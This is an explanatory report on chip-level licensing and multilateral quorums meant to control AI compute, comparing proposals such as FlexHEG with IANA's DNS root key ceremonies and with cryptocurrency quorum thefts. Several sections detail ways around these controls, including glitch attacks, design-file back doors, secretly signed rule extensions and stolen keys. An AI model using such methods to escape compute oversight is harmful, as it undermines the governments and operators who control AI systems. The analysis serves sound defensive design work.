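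The tiny probabilities also hold only if the attacker gets one try. If a glitch opens 1% of the locked blocks and leaves the others unharmed, repeating it will open all 1,000 after about 750 tries on average. Petrie suggests adding circuits that detect a glitch and reset the allowance. If each new glitch also reset the blocks that were already open, the attacker would have to open all the blocks at once. The detectors may therefore matter as much as the number of blocks.

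Ansari also sees redundancy as the design's strength, and sees its weakness as the lack of a tamper-proof boundary around the blocks, which lie exposed across the chip. Ansari prefers an enclosed guarantee processor where the stakes are higher. The exposure matters less than it would on a chip that stores secrets, because the main design has none to read. An attacker could still alter the circuits, though, and Petrie lists a secure enclosure as a possible addition.

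### Failures that every block shares

Redundancy helps only if the blocks fail separately, and copies of the same circuit share its mistakes. Until 2022, some versions of Java accepted an ECDSA signature made entirely of zeros as valid for any message. If the blocks had a flaw like that, an attacker could unlock them all with the same fake license. Java's developers could release a patch, but a circuit can't be patched after it is manufactured. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of how AI can help engineers check chip designs, warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can go unnoticed until the chips are in use.

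The blocks also share the chip's power supply. If someone could disturb it so that every random number generator drew from the same set of only a million or so values, old licenses would start to work again. A licensed cluster of 1,000 chips could collect licenses for most of those values in a day, and smuggled chips could reuse them indefinitely unless each license was tied to a specific chip. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, but this helps only if no single disturbance can affect them all.

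Another shared part is the processor that carries nonces and licenses. It can't unlock the chip, but an attacker who took control of its software could shut the chip down by withholding licenses, without any keyholder refusing to sign.

The most serious weakness the blocks share is the design file. A factory prints every block on every chip from the same file, so someone who altered it before production could put a back door in all of them. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, and taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If a factory secretly altered 10,000 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the back door were already in the file, the chips would match the file, and only someone who understood the design in detail could find it.

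A few people who can change the design file unnoticed can get around any quorum, as with the chipmaker's firmware key. Governments that don't trust one another would each need to inspect the design and the factory.

### Blocks that work differently

Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block in each chip so that they don't all fail in the same way. Some could use the main design with other signature algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones. Others would leave out a part that the main design depends on.

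| Kind of block | What a license proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | The issuer signed this random nonce | Depends on the random number generator and the signature algorithm |
| No random numbers | The issuer signed this block's identity and license count | Depends on writing to permanent memory |
| No public keys | The issuer knows the block's secret key | A thief can try to read the key from the chip |
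| No cryptography | The issuer knows some of the block's secret bits | Every license gives away part of the secret |

The block without random numbers builds its nonce from a permanent identity and a counter, so the keyholders can also tell which block the request came from. The counter advances by burning one bit of permanent memory per license, and 2,000 bits are enough for five years of daily licenses. Burning a bit takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably get from one shared circuit. An attacker who disabled that circuit might stop the counters from advancing and then use the same license repeatedly.

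The block without public keys relies on AES-256, an encryption method in which both sides hold the same secret key. Petrie says a protected AES circuit takes 20 square micrometers in an older manufacturing process, but that is enough for only a few dozen gates. *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2016) reports a version with shorter keys that needs about 6,000 gates. Ten thousand 6,000-gate circuits would still take only 0.3% of an H100, so Petrie's conclusion that the circuits take up little of the chip still holds.

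Secret keys suit a quorum less well. To count keyholders, each block would need a different key for each keyholder, and whoever loaded the keys at the factory could have copied them all. The hash tree would not reduce the work either, because each block would have its own keys and so need its own answer.

The block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows. Its nonce selects 50 of them, and the license must supply their values. Petrie estimates that 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker who had saved all the licenses would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits needed for a new one. With a one-second delay per guess, trying every combination would take about a year.

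That estimate assumes the attacker must answer whatever nonce comes up. If restarting the chip produces a new nonce, the attacker can wait for an easy one. About one nonce in 2,100 requires 13 or fewer unknown bits, and trying every combination of 13 bits takes less than two and a half hours. Even if each restart took a minute, the attacker would usually be done within two days. The block could prevent this by using each secret bit only once, but it would then depend on permanent memory again to record which bits it had used.

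When a chip mixes designs, the placement of each kind of block also matters. If one kind guards the left half of the chip and another guards the right, an attacker who breaks one kind can use half the chip. If both kinds guard every path, the attacker has to break both, but a fault in either can lock out a lawful owner.

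## Design on paper: rules and licenses that several governments must sign

Petrie's off-switch paper leaves open how several governments could share the power to license a chip. FlexHEG, the proposal behind the signature-counting loop, covers that question at length. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes chips that receive rules set by a multilateral process through regular broadcasts carrying several signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places the guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, in an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone broke in.

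Governments could sign either rules or licenses. A rule applies to every chip and might, for example, forbid training a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. A license applies to a particular chip or activity, so the issuer can accept one owner and refuse another. Most of the published detail concerns rules, but the processor could count signatures on licenses in the same way. Ansari rates FlexHEG licenses as still requiring R&D.

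### Rules that expire

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a basic configuration that they consider simple and likely to work.

1. Every approver must sign a change to the rules. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the factory would load their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Each version of the rules has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the processor locks the chip.
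3. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

Suppose there are five approvers, A to E, and version 7 of the rules expires on April 1. If all five sign version 8 in March, owners install it before the deadline and keep using their chips. If E rejects version 8, A, B and C can sign an extension that keeps version 7 in force until July 1.

Because all five states must sign, four of them can't write a rule that singles out the fifth. A state also can't abandon the agreement by loosening the rules on chips it already has. It could still leave by making new chips without a guarantee processor, but that would take time, and the other states could react.

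The expiry date stops owners from staying on old rules. If governments instead asked owners to prove which version their chips run and punished those who fell behind, a state could put off its own installation until everyone else had finished, and for a while only its chips could do what the new rules forbid. With an expiry date, that advantage can last only until the old version expires. Aarne and Petrie would give the earliest versions only about a month, so that bug fixes reach every chip quickly.

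An expiry date requires a clock that the chip's owner can't change, which the firmware design lacked. FlexHEG would put a battery-powered clock inside the enclosure, where Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect the tamper sensors to protect it too (*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2024). Licenses could then expire, so a stockpile of them would be worthless after a few months.

The extension prevents one approver from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. In the example, changing the rules takes five signatures, but shutting the chips down takes three refusals, because two refusals still leave enough signatures for an extension. With three approvers, two refusals are enough to shut the chips down, and Aarne and Petrie warn that two could use that threat to make demands of the third. Even when all the approvers act in good faith, an extension can delay new rules.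 If all five agree on version 8 on April 10, an owner can keep running version 7 until July 1.

An extension can only leave the rules as they are, which is a serious problem if one approver has learned to evade them. Suppose E finds a flaw that frees its own chips. The other four could patch the flaw or drop the rules for themselves, but either rule change needs E's signature. Without it, they can only extend version 7, which now restrains everyone except E, or let it expire, which shuts down everyone's chips except E's. Aarne and Petrie think that the mere possibility of this situation could make binding rules unacceptable to key states.

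They compare binding rules with an agreement under which chips only report what they have done. Their model has two rival blocs and gives continued cooperation a value of 1. Winning an AI race is worth w, while losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first bloc to cheat would otherwise win, cheating doesn't pay as long as

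w × (1 − c) × p < 1

With w at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement holds if p is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, p must be below 56%. Binding rules tend to raise p because the bloc that obeyed them needs time to free its own chips, whereas under a reporting agreement it can respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think reporting would probably be more stable if it were enough to control the risks. They note that reporting can't stop a smuggler who refuses to report, while a rule inside the chip still applies after the chip goes missing.

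### Signing two sets of rules at once

An approver could also sign the new rules in public and the old ones in private. Suppose one signature were enough to extend a version of the rules. After new evidence of danger, all five approvers adopt a stricter version 8. B then secretly extends version 7 and keeps using it in some of its own data centers, where the chips cannot detect that version 8 exists.

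If extensions need a majority, B has to find two accomplices. Requiring four signatures raises that to three, but it also lets any two approvers shut down every chip by refusing to extend.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest rollback protection and having chips prove remotely which version they run. This works only for chips that report, so B could claim that 2,000 chips had gone missing in transit and run them on version 7 at a secret site.

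Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research, and backups look difficult. If B stored its key in two devices in case one failed, each device could sign a different version unless they shared a record. B would also hold its own signing device for years, so the enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a government with unlimited time.

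If approvers used a multisignature, one leaked copy of a secret extension would identify everyone who had signed it, whereas a threshold signature would prove only that enough approvers had signed.

### Unanimity or a vote

Under unanimity, a new restriction passes only if even the approver least worried about AI consents. A larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant member and takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume only a handful of approvers. Smaller states could share one place.

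Unanimity has the opposite effect when governments want to loosen a rule, because the most cautious approver decides. The starting rules therefore matter as much as the voting system. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious AI incident, new chips might start with a ban on all large workloads, and governments would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. If every exception needed unanimity, one cautious government could keep the ban in place for years.

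The alternative is an m-of-n vote. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might bargain for a vote. But the other voters could combine against a single state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in that country, or by threatening to do so until it shared its technology.

A state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block new rules by itself, where k is the same as m. Aarne and Petrie give the minimum as n − k, which is one vote too few. If a rule needs 10 of 15 votes, a state with five votes leaves ten for the others, which is enough to pass the rule. The state needs six votes to block it.

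Weighted votes can give some members a veto and not others. If three major powers have four votes each, six smaller states have one each, and a rule needs 15 of the 18 votes to pass, then any four votes can block it. Each major power therefore has a veto, while smaller states can block a rule only if four of them act together. The three powers still need at least three smaller states to pass anything.

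Aarne and Petrie expect major states to hold out for a veto in any voting system, so they concentrate on designs that require unanimous approval. Belfield describes shared control over large training runs as "akin to distributing a veto". But if A's leaders were using AI to seize power, a veto would let A block any new rule meant to stop them, whereas under a four-of-five vote the other four governments could overrule it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this advantage, and suggest that states might accept voting if they were sufficiently unsure who would be outvoted, though the leading AI powers can probably guess.

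### One signature or every signature

The number of signatures a license needs also determines how many governments it takes to switch a chip off. Petrie and colleagues' 2025 report mentions licenses that need signatures from any one government, a majority, or all of them. With five governments, these rules would have the following effects.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it allows |
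|---|---|---|---|
| One | Five | One government shuts down another's chips | One government licenses its own dangerous cluster |
| Three | Three | One or two governments do either | Three governments together do either |
| Five | One | One government licenses its own dangerous cluster | One government shuts down everyone's chips |

Aarne and Petrie propose the one-signature version as a safeguard against governments that abuse the system. If any of several major states can license a chip, all of them must agree to disable it. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for location checks. A chip could trust landmark servers in several countries, so that no single country could disable it by manipulating its own servers.

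Letting any one of the five governments license a chip protects owners well, but it does little against the dangers licenses are meant to address. A smuggled chip works again as soon as one of the governments is willing to license it. A government planning to seize power can sign for its own data centers.

When every government must sign, any one of them can block the others' licenses by refusing. Aarne and Petrie discuss using this veto deliberately, so that each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. Countries that were falling behind could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share technology. They compare this to a milder form of "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that rival states would deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They would not expect anyone to use the veto regularly.

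Requiring every signature also makes it easier to deal with chips that a government says it has lost. If all five governments must sign, A knows that B's missing chips will stop working when their last licenses expire, because A has not signed new ones. If one signature is enough, A needs proof that none of the other four has signed. With three of five, A needs proof that at least two of them have not. Petrie and Aarne noted that proving someone did not sign is hard.

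A chip could apply different quorums to different work. Everyday use might need a license from any one government, while a very large training run might need licenses from all five. This would limit the harm one hostile government could do by refusing to sign, and still prevent any government from approving its own most dangerous project alone. But the guarantee processors would have to recognize a large run spread across thousands of chips, which is much harder than counting signatures. Even without starting another large run, a government could also misuse models it had already trained.

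The hardware that does the counting presents a similar choice. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. A back door in one processor would then not be enough to get forged rules accepted, but a hidden fault in either could shut the device down. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered using three processors from different manufacturers and following any two that agreed, so a forgery would be accepted only if two processors were compromised.

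### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

A refusal does less damage if the chip can always do some work without a license. The 2024 interim report proposed a permanent fallback that would limit only the size of a cluster. By default, a chip would exchange data with other chips only slowly. An owner who wanted a faster cluster would name its members, and the members' processors would check that they all had the same list and that the total computing power was below the limit. Traffic with anything off the list would stay slow, so the owner couldn't usefully join many small clusters into a large one.

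If the limit were 100 H100s, a cluster of that size would need more than nine years to reach 10²⁵ operations at the speeds assumed earlier. The limit would do much less to stop people from running finished models, because the owner of 10,000 chips could divide them into 100 clusters, each with its own copy of any model that fits. That might be enough for plotters who want AI systems to replace uncooperative officials.

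Petrie and colleagues' 2025 report compares the fallback to a bill of rights. It also describes workloads that authorities could approve permanently, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. Owners who ran only approved models might never need a license, and only developers would have to apply. But people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the approval. A state that could approve workloads alone could also exempt itself from the shared rules. A permanent approval should therefore need at least as many signatures as a rule change.

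A generous fallback would make the choice of quorum less contentious. A state that lost a vote could decline the new rules and use the fallback instead, so Aarne and Petrie think m-of-n voting would become easier to accept. They add that governments might no longer need the extension procedure, since expired rules would not shut everything down. A veto would also be easier to defend, because chips that serve hospitals or banks could run on the fallback while research on new models would need every major power's consent. Still, they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

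Setting the limit is difficult. Petrie and Aarne point out that a high limit leaves little for the rules to govern, and a low one is almost the same as no fallback. The limit also has to stay right for years, because governments can't tighten it later. As algorithms improve, 100 chips will do more, and smuggled chips will keep whatever value the fallback gives them.

### A quorum to change the quorum

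Governments will join and leave, and eventually one of them will lose a key. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the design, Dalrymple (2025) called for a "quorum to change the quorum". An update can replace both the list of signers and the number of signatures required, so one government could start alone and later sign an update that moved its chips to a three-of-five rule, without new hardware. The off-switch design can't do this, because its public keys are part of the circuits.

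This flexibility means the rules are only as safe as the procedure for changing the signers. Suppose a new rule needs five of five signatures, but a change to the quorum needs only three. Three governments could lower the requirement for new rules to three and then write whatever rules they liked. Requiring all five signatures for both changes prevents this, but then losing one key permanently blocks any change to the rules or the membership. With four of five, the group can replace one lost key, but four members can also expel the fifth. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen keys, deleted keys, and the consequences of letting updates change who votes as open questions.

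When control moves from one government to five, a chip that never installs the handover update still accepts commands signed with the first government's key, and that government can keep extending the old version. The new members could be sure only of chips that had proved they were running the new version. If the first government had hidden some chips before the handover, it would still control them alone.

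Dalrymple also wanted updates to be possible perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Chips in isolated data centers could receive them through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Ten minutes is too short for five governments to deliberate, so each would have to delegate its signature to an official on duty or to software. Petrie and Aarne's idea of different thresholds for different updates could limit the risk of delegating signatures. A small quorum might be able to impose a halt that expires after a few days, while lasting changes would still need every government's signature. The rules would also have to restrict repeated halts, or the small quorum could keep renewing one.

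Dalrymple's other demand was that updates should be able to permanently rule out certain policies. Governments could then promise, for example, that they would never make chips report on their owners. The 2025 report, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognize one in a proposed update. The check would also have to sit in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could repair, and those in power might choose not to limit their own future options.

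Some limits would be easier to enforce. If the bottom layer counted the signatures itself, it could reject any update that set m below three by comparing two numbers. Aarne and Petrie describe an even simpler safeguard, letting owners decide whether to install updates. Owners would then accept only changes that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. But governments would have to include any license requirement from the start, because few owners would volunteer for one later.

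## Observed practice: how long-running key quorums create, store and replace keys

No group of governments has yet shared the keys to a chip, but other key quorums have run for years. One of the best documented protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. The root zone, at the top of that system, lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other ending. It has carried digital signatures since July 2010, so a computer looking up a name can reject a forged answer.

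Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs it every day with its own key. The root key signs only the keys used for this daily signing, about four times a year. Computers that look up names store the public half of the root key, much as an AI chip would store a license issuer's public key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates domain names, operates the root key under the name IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority).

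### Who can use the root key

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the rules for managing the DNS root zone's key-signing key. IANA keeps the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing it, at two guarded sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Volunteers share control of the key and may not be affiliated with ICANN, IANA or Verisign.

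| Role | Number of people | What each person controls | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | Seven at each site | A metal key to a deposit box that contains a smart card | Three of seven to use the root key |
| Recovery share holder | Seven | A share of the key that decrypts the backups | Five of seven to restore the root key |
| Staff | Several | Access to the safe room or to one of the safes | Four for a signing |

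Signing therefore takes at least seven people. IANA chose the combinations so that, if 5% of the people are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group being able to act is below one in a million. The officers supply only part of that protection, because if each independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270.

IANA uses secret sharing for recovery. Its safes contain encrypted copies of the root key, and seven share holders in different parts of the world keep pieces of the decryption key in tamper-evident bags. Recovery takes both a backup and five share holders, so neither the share holders nor staff who take the backups can recover the key alone. Requiring five people rather than three makes sense because a restored backup is another working copy of the root key, whereas three officers can only use a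 device in a guarded room with cameras running.

The officers have less power than "three of seven" suggests, because their smart cards never leave the site. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, published in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) instructs staff to drill open the deposit boxes, and film themselves doing it, if too few officers can attend and the current signatures are about to expire. The quorum is a barrier to outsiders, but IANA's own staff face only locked boxes, cameras and auditors, which would probably expose misuse but might not prevent it.

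IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 officers and share holders from 17 countries, but every smart card and every device that holds the key is in the United States. The US government could therefore seize everything needed to sign without asking any of the volunteers. To prevent this, a multinational license quorum would need each government to keep its own key on its own territory.

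The US government considered dividing the root key among institutions. A 2008 diagram titled *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* gave a share of it to each of several separate operators. That would have been a much closer precedent for chip licensing than the eventual arrangement, in which IANA became the single operator.

### A signing ceremony

IANA publishes a script for each ceremony and streams it live. A routine one goes roughly like this:

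1. Verisign sends IANA the public keys it will use in the next quarter.
2. An administrator and a witness open the safe room, and two safe controllers open the safes.
3. Three officers unlock their deposit boxes and take out their smart cards.
4. Staff carry Verisign's request to the signing computer on removable media, because that computer has no network connection. They check the request's hash with Verisign by phone or another separate channel.
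5. The three cards go into the security module one at a time, and it signs nine sets of keys.
6. Staff lock everything away, and the administrator stores copies of the logs on and off the site.

There are nine sets because IANA divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days. Each signature lasts 21 days, so neighboring signatures overlap. The ceremony takes place at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves time to handle the worst case, discovering on the day of the ceremony that the root key is lost. IANA commits to creating a substitute within 48 hours and then giving at least 30 days' public notice. Those two steps take 32 days, and Verisign already has signatures for the 33 days before the quarter begins.

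An outside accounting firm audits the operation every year. IANA keeps its audit records on site for at least a year and in an archive for at least ten more. It publishes 16 supporting policies and procedures, on topics ranging from passwords to handing the job to a successor.

### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th Root Key Signing Key ceremony, staff in El Segundo found during routine maintenance that a security mechanism on a safe had failed. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that the contents were not at risk, but staff could not get them out. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, told its mailing list that the ceremony might move to the replica site in Culpeper (Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*).

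A locksmith drilled the safe instead, as its manufacturer recommends. According to an attendee's account, APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), the work should have taken a few hours but took two days. Staff then fitted a new lock, and the ceremony began about three days late. The delay did no harm because nobody needed the new signatures for another 45 days. A three-day delay could stop many chips on six-day licenses if operators had no reserve.

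Two months later the officers couldn't travel, so IANA moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and held it with as few people in the room as possible. Four officers sent in their deposit-box keys, and staff acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that ICANN's board approved the plan and that the ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three.

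IANA had added this kind of extended signing to its disaster procedure only 16 days earlier. IANA's public log, *Key Signing Ceremonies*, records another nine-month signing in February 2021, so two ceremonies covered 18 months instead of the usual six.

The arrangement kept the internet's signatures valid, but it suspended much of the independence that the quorum is supposed to provide. Staff had the security modules, the cards and the officers' metal keys, so an officer watching remotely could object but couldn't withhold a card. In a license scheme, anyone trying to seize power during an emergency could cite it as a convincing reason to ask the other keyholders for the same concession.

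IANA's rules do not allow a signature to expire more than 180 days in the future, so staff lock away stockpiled signatures with later expiry dates and send them to Verisign as they come within the limit. If nine months of chip licenses were stored this way in a safe, whoever controlled the safe could keep a cluster running for that long, whatever the keyholders had decided since.

### Replacing the root key

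Replacing the root key is slow because millions of separately run systems may depend on it. IANA first publishes the new key in the root zone, with a signature from the old one. Systems that follow the automatic procedure trust the new key after they have seen it for 30 days. IANA then starts signing with the new key while the old one is still published, and later uses the old key to sign its own revocation. Until the revocation, IANA can postpone or reverse every step.

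| Step | First replacement | Current replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the new key | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| Copy it to the other site | February 2017 | July 2024 |
| Start signing with it | October 2018 | October 2026 |
| Destroy the old key | May and August 2019 | From April 2027 (planned) |

The first switch was planned for October 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year because data suggested that some systems had not picked up the new key. BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test* reports that the few problems in 2018 were quickly fixed and did not justify returning to the old key.

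The current replacement is years late. ICANN originally planned to replace the key every three years, and it attributes the delay to the pandemic and to new security modules. IANA had generated a replacement in April 2023 and copied it to the other site, but the new modules required another key. The old key therefore signed for eight years, although IANA's policy is to choose key lengths for about five years of expected use.

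In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the systems sending it data had adopted the new key. IANA switched to it on October 11. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's .jp domain registry, relays ICANN's statement four days later that the switch had gone as planned but that ICANN was assessing reports of effects on some systems. IANA will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

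Replacing keys would be harder for a license authority. Owners of systems that check the root zone want the new key because their systems stop working properly without it, and they can install it by hand if the automatic update fails. If someone stole enough license keys to issue licenses, the owners of smuggled chips would want to keep the old keys. They could refuse every update and buy licenses from the thief. Revocation would reach honest owners first and might never reach the smuggled chips.

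### Replacing the people

IANA has much more experience with replacing people. Of the 21 officers and share holders who started in 2010, four remain, and the list shows 19 replacements in total. IANA also has 12 vetted backups. Its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* requires officers who resign to serve until a successor can take over at a ceremony. IANA can dismiss an officer who misses every ceremony for a year. It retires at most one long-serving officer per scheduled ceremony, so that it doesn't lose their experience all at once.

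Share holders do not attend regular ceremonies, so a lost share could go unnoticed for years if IANA did not check annually that each holder still has their share. When the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, a share holder, died in 2021, six holders remained until a successor took over in 2022. During that time, recovery would still have been possible after the loss of one more share, but not two.

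None of these changes required a new root key. A replacement officer can receive a metal key, and IANA can issue new cards for the same security module. Share refresh would let a license authority make similar changes without replacing its threshold key.

### Nuclear weapons that need an outside code

The root key affects which signatures computers trust, but it doesn't switch machines on. The closest deployed case of hardware that needs an outside code is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that Sastry and colleagues cited as a precedent. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Allied troops might have seized the weapons at some bases, and a local commander might have tried to use one without permission.

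The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Senior commanders hold the codes and release them only with an order. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A thief could have the weapon in a workshop for months, as a smuggler could with a chip, so the designers built the lock into the weapon's internal circuits to make it difficult to bypass.

The weapon lock also differs greatly from chip licensing. A weapon sits idle for almost all of its life, so the lock causes little trouble until someone needs the weapon, whereas a licensed chip needs permission continuously. The weapon's code does not expire after a set amount of use. Several people must take part, but they all answer to the same president, so the lock is not a precedent for an arrangement in which governments can refuse one another.

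The military disliked even this much dependence on an outside code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had set the launch locks on those missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said commanders feared that the locks would delay a launch, and that crews had a checklist step to confirm that nobody had dialed in any other digits. The Air Force denied to Congress, in a statement made public in 2014, that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair wrote from experience and the Air Force had an interest in denying his claim, so it is plausible but unproven. The Minuteman lock blocked the launch rather than the arming of the warhead, so it was similar to a permissive action link but not strictly one.

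The US Navy kept comparable locks off its submarine missiles until the 1990s because a submarine might be unable to receive a code when it needed one.

A license scheme could fail in the way Blair described without anyone changing a chip. Keyholders whose economies depend on AI would be under pressure never to cause an outage, and the easiest way to avoid one is to have a server sign every request. The chips would still require three valid signatures out of five, but the signatures would no longer show that any keyholder had reviewed the request. IANA's public PIN is less dangerous, because a thief who knows it still needs three cards from locked boxes.

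### What a license authority would need

Petrie's list of possible attacks on the off-switch and ways to counter them includes some of the most specific advice on keys in the chip literature. The FlexHEG reports add a way to change the signers. Neither source provides a set of operating rules like IANA's.

| Task | Root key | Chip proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Create the key | One device generates it in front of witnesses | Petrie sets no procedure |
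| Store the key | Certified security modules, with two makes in use | Petrie recommends certified modules but not different makers |
| Back it up | Encrypted copies at both sites, which five of seven share holders can unlock | Petrie recommends encrypted copies in several places but not who can unlock them |
| Limit the damage of a theft | One key for the whole world | Petrie suggests different keys for different batches of chips |
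| Replace a keyholder | New cards, same root key | FlexHEG would update the list of signers, while Petrie's keys are fixed |
| Keep a public record | Scripts, logs, live video and a yearly audit | Petrie sets no requirement |
| Handle an emergency | Substitute key within 48 hours | Petrie covers lost communications, and FlexHEG leaves stolen and deleted keys as open questions |

The root ceremony is not a model for creating a key among rivals, because the security module generates the whole root key and the witnesses have to trust its maker. Distributed key generation would avoid this problem for a threshold signature. With a multisignature, each government could make its own key at home and publish the public half.

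Using hardware from different makers matters for the same reason. IANA began using Thales modules alongside its older Keyper devices in 2024, but each module contains a whole key, so a flaw in either make could expose a root key. Different makes would help much more in a three-of-five multisignature. With at least three makes, the keys could be divided so that no more than two keyholders used the same make. A flaw in one make could then expose at most two keys, and a fault that disabled it would leave at least three keyholders able to sign.

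Separate keys for each batch limit the damage from a theft only if a thief can't take them all together. If a million chips were divided into ten batches, each with its own set of keys, stealing three keys for one batch would expose 100,000 chips. But if each keyholder stored all ten of its keys in one device, an attacker who broke into three devices would expose all million chips. Each keyholder could prevent this by keeping its keys in ten places, but it would then have ten sites to guard.

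A public record of approved licenses would help inspectors, though a chip without a network connection couldn't consult it. An inspector who found a license in a chip but no matching entry in the record would know that the keyholders had signed in secret or that someone had stolen their keys.

For emergencies, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, and satellite links or couriers to carry requests and licenses. These measures cover an outage but not the replacement of a lost key. If an authority needed the 32 days that IANA allows, a chip with a six-day license and no reserve would stop working 26 days before the new key was ready. A 33-day license would cover the gap but would make every refusal slower to take effect. IANA can keep a long reserve with little downside because it has no reason to cut anybody off quickly.

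### Where the comparison breaks down

IANA signs about four times a year. Even if a license authority combined the requests from all chips into one hash tree an hour, it would sign 8,760 times a year. It could not fly in three officers for each signing, and it would be hard to keep up that pace with an offline signing computer.

Dividing the work as the root zone does could avoid this. The keyholders could meet once a quarter to approve a working key, which a server would use to sign individual licenses. Each chip would check that a quorum had approved the working key and that the key had signed its license. The chips would need a trusted clock, like FlexHEG's, to check whether the approval had expired. The larger drawback is that whoever controlled the server could license any chip for the rest of the quarter, so the collusion threshold for individual licenses would fall from three to one.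 Verisign has a similar position in the root zone, since it signs the list every day without the officers.

The officers' task is also much easier to agree on. They confirm that a request came from Verisign and that the staff followed the script, without having to decide whether a data center belongs to a smuggler or whether a government is about to misuse its own cluster. By August 2026 IANA had held 62 numbered ceremonies, and none of the delays in its log are attributed to officers refusing to sign. That record is good evidence that volunteers in many countries can keep a quorum working through deaths, retirements and broken locks, but almost no evidence about how a quorum would work if its members wanted different outcomes.

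## Observed failures: quorums that were robbed, deceived or locked out

Quorums that guard cryptocurrency are attacked far more often than the one that guards the DNS root key. A transfer with enough valid signatures is hard to reverse, and the thief can start spending within minutes. Firms that lose money often explain publicly how it happened, so most of the detailed cases of failed quorums come from cryptocurrency. But the clearest case of keyholders locking themselves out is an election run by cryptographers.

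### Stolen keys at Ronin and Harmony

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved coins between Ronin and the Ethereum network over a bridge, a system that holds coins on one network and releases them when their owner withdraws. Nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions, each had a key, and any five could approve a withdrawal. On March 23, 2022, an attacker obtained five signatures on two forged withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reported a loss of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin worth about a dollar. The stolen coins were worth more than $620 million at the time.

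Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker phished one employee with a targeted message and worked from there into the company's systems, gaining access to all four keys. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an organization that ran another validator. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked the Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and the Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it to get the signature.

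The five-of-nine rule therefore did not protect against someone inside Sky Mavis's systems. Without the old permission, the attacker would have needed only one more validator.

Ronin raised the threshold from five of its nine validators to eight as soon as it discovered the theft. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the network. Under the new threshold, two stalled validators can stop all withdrawals. A company running four validators could also stop withdrawals by itself, which it couldn't do under the old rule.

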